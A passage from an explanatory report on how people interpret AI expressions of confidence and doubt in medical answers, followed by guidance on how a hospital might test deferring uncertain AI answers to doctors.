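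People's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token-based confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, which is a problem for any system that gives a paragraph of reasoning with each diagnosis.

People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at identifying errors. But their own answers were no more accurate, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. A clinician who notices the model's doubt may be able to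 correct its answer.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of an AI expressing doubt in its answers to medical questions. In the study, 404 members of the public answered eight yes-or-no questions. Most of them had help from a fictional AI search engine that got half of the questions right. Participants could also follow its links or search the internet. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

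| Version of the AI | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No doubt expressed | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half the answers | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| "It's not clear, but" on half the answers | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | – | 74.2 |

First-person doubt improved accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal version had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The researchers had placed the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It seems to have worked by making people check more. People in the first-person group searched the internet themselves for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others.

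Even so, people with no AI did at least as well as any group that had it. The AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, so this result may not hold for more accurate systems. First-person expressions of doubt also made people less willing to use the AI in future. If a hospital's system expresses doubt too often, staff may stop using it or learn to ignore the warnings.

Both studies tested members of the public, and clinicians could respond differently. They know more about medicine, but a busy doctor may have less time to check than a study participant paid to answer eight questions.

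### Designing a local test

A hospital that wants to use deferral needs to test it on its own cases and settle the main choices, such as the prompt and the cut-off, before it sees the results. Otherwise it can keep adjusting them until one combination looks good by luck.

The hospital should first fix the exact prompt and model version. In the tissue study, two runs of the same prompt at a temperature of zero gave different answers for 3 per cent of one sample of patches, and the online service did not show which model version was running. If either changes later, the hospital should repeat the test.

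The test cases should come from one specialty, since calibration differs between specialties, and should include about the same share of positive cases as the clinic sees. Testing each group of patients separately is safer. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also recommend choosing the cut-off on one set of patients, testing it on another, and comparing the cut-off with a rule based only on the model's answer.

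If a clinic gets 200 answers a day and a doctor has time to check 30, the doctor can review 15 per cent of them. A saturated model gives many answers the same stated confidence, so the only available cut-offs might send 4 per cent or 70 per cent of answers to the doctor. To send 15 per cent, the clinic would need another signal to break the ties, or would have to choose among the tied answers at random.

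If that signal is agreement between repeated replies, the number of repeats also has to be set. With five repeats, a cut-off of 0.9 requires all the replies to match, but with ten it allows one to differ.

The error target determines how many graded cases the test needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, a hospital needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. These numbers hold if the cases are independent and the cut-off is chosen beforehand. If the system accepts a quarter of answers, as Gemma 4 did at the 10 per cent target, the hospital would have to grade about 240 cases to get 59 accepted answers.

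Checking should continue after the test, because neither signal will flag for the doctor an error that the model repeats consistently and with high stated confidence. The clinic could keep five of its 30 daily reviews for accepted answers picked at random.
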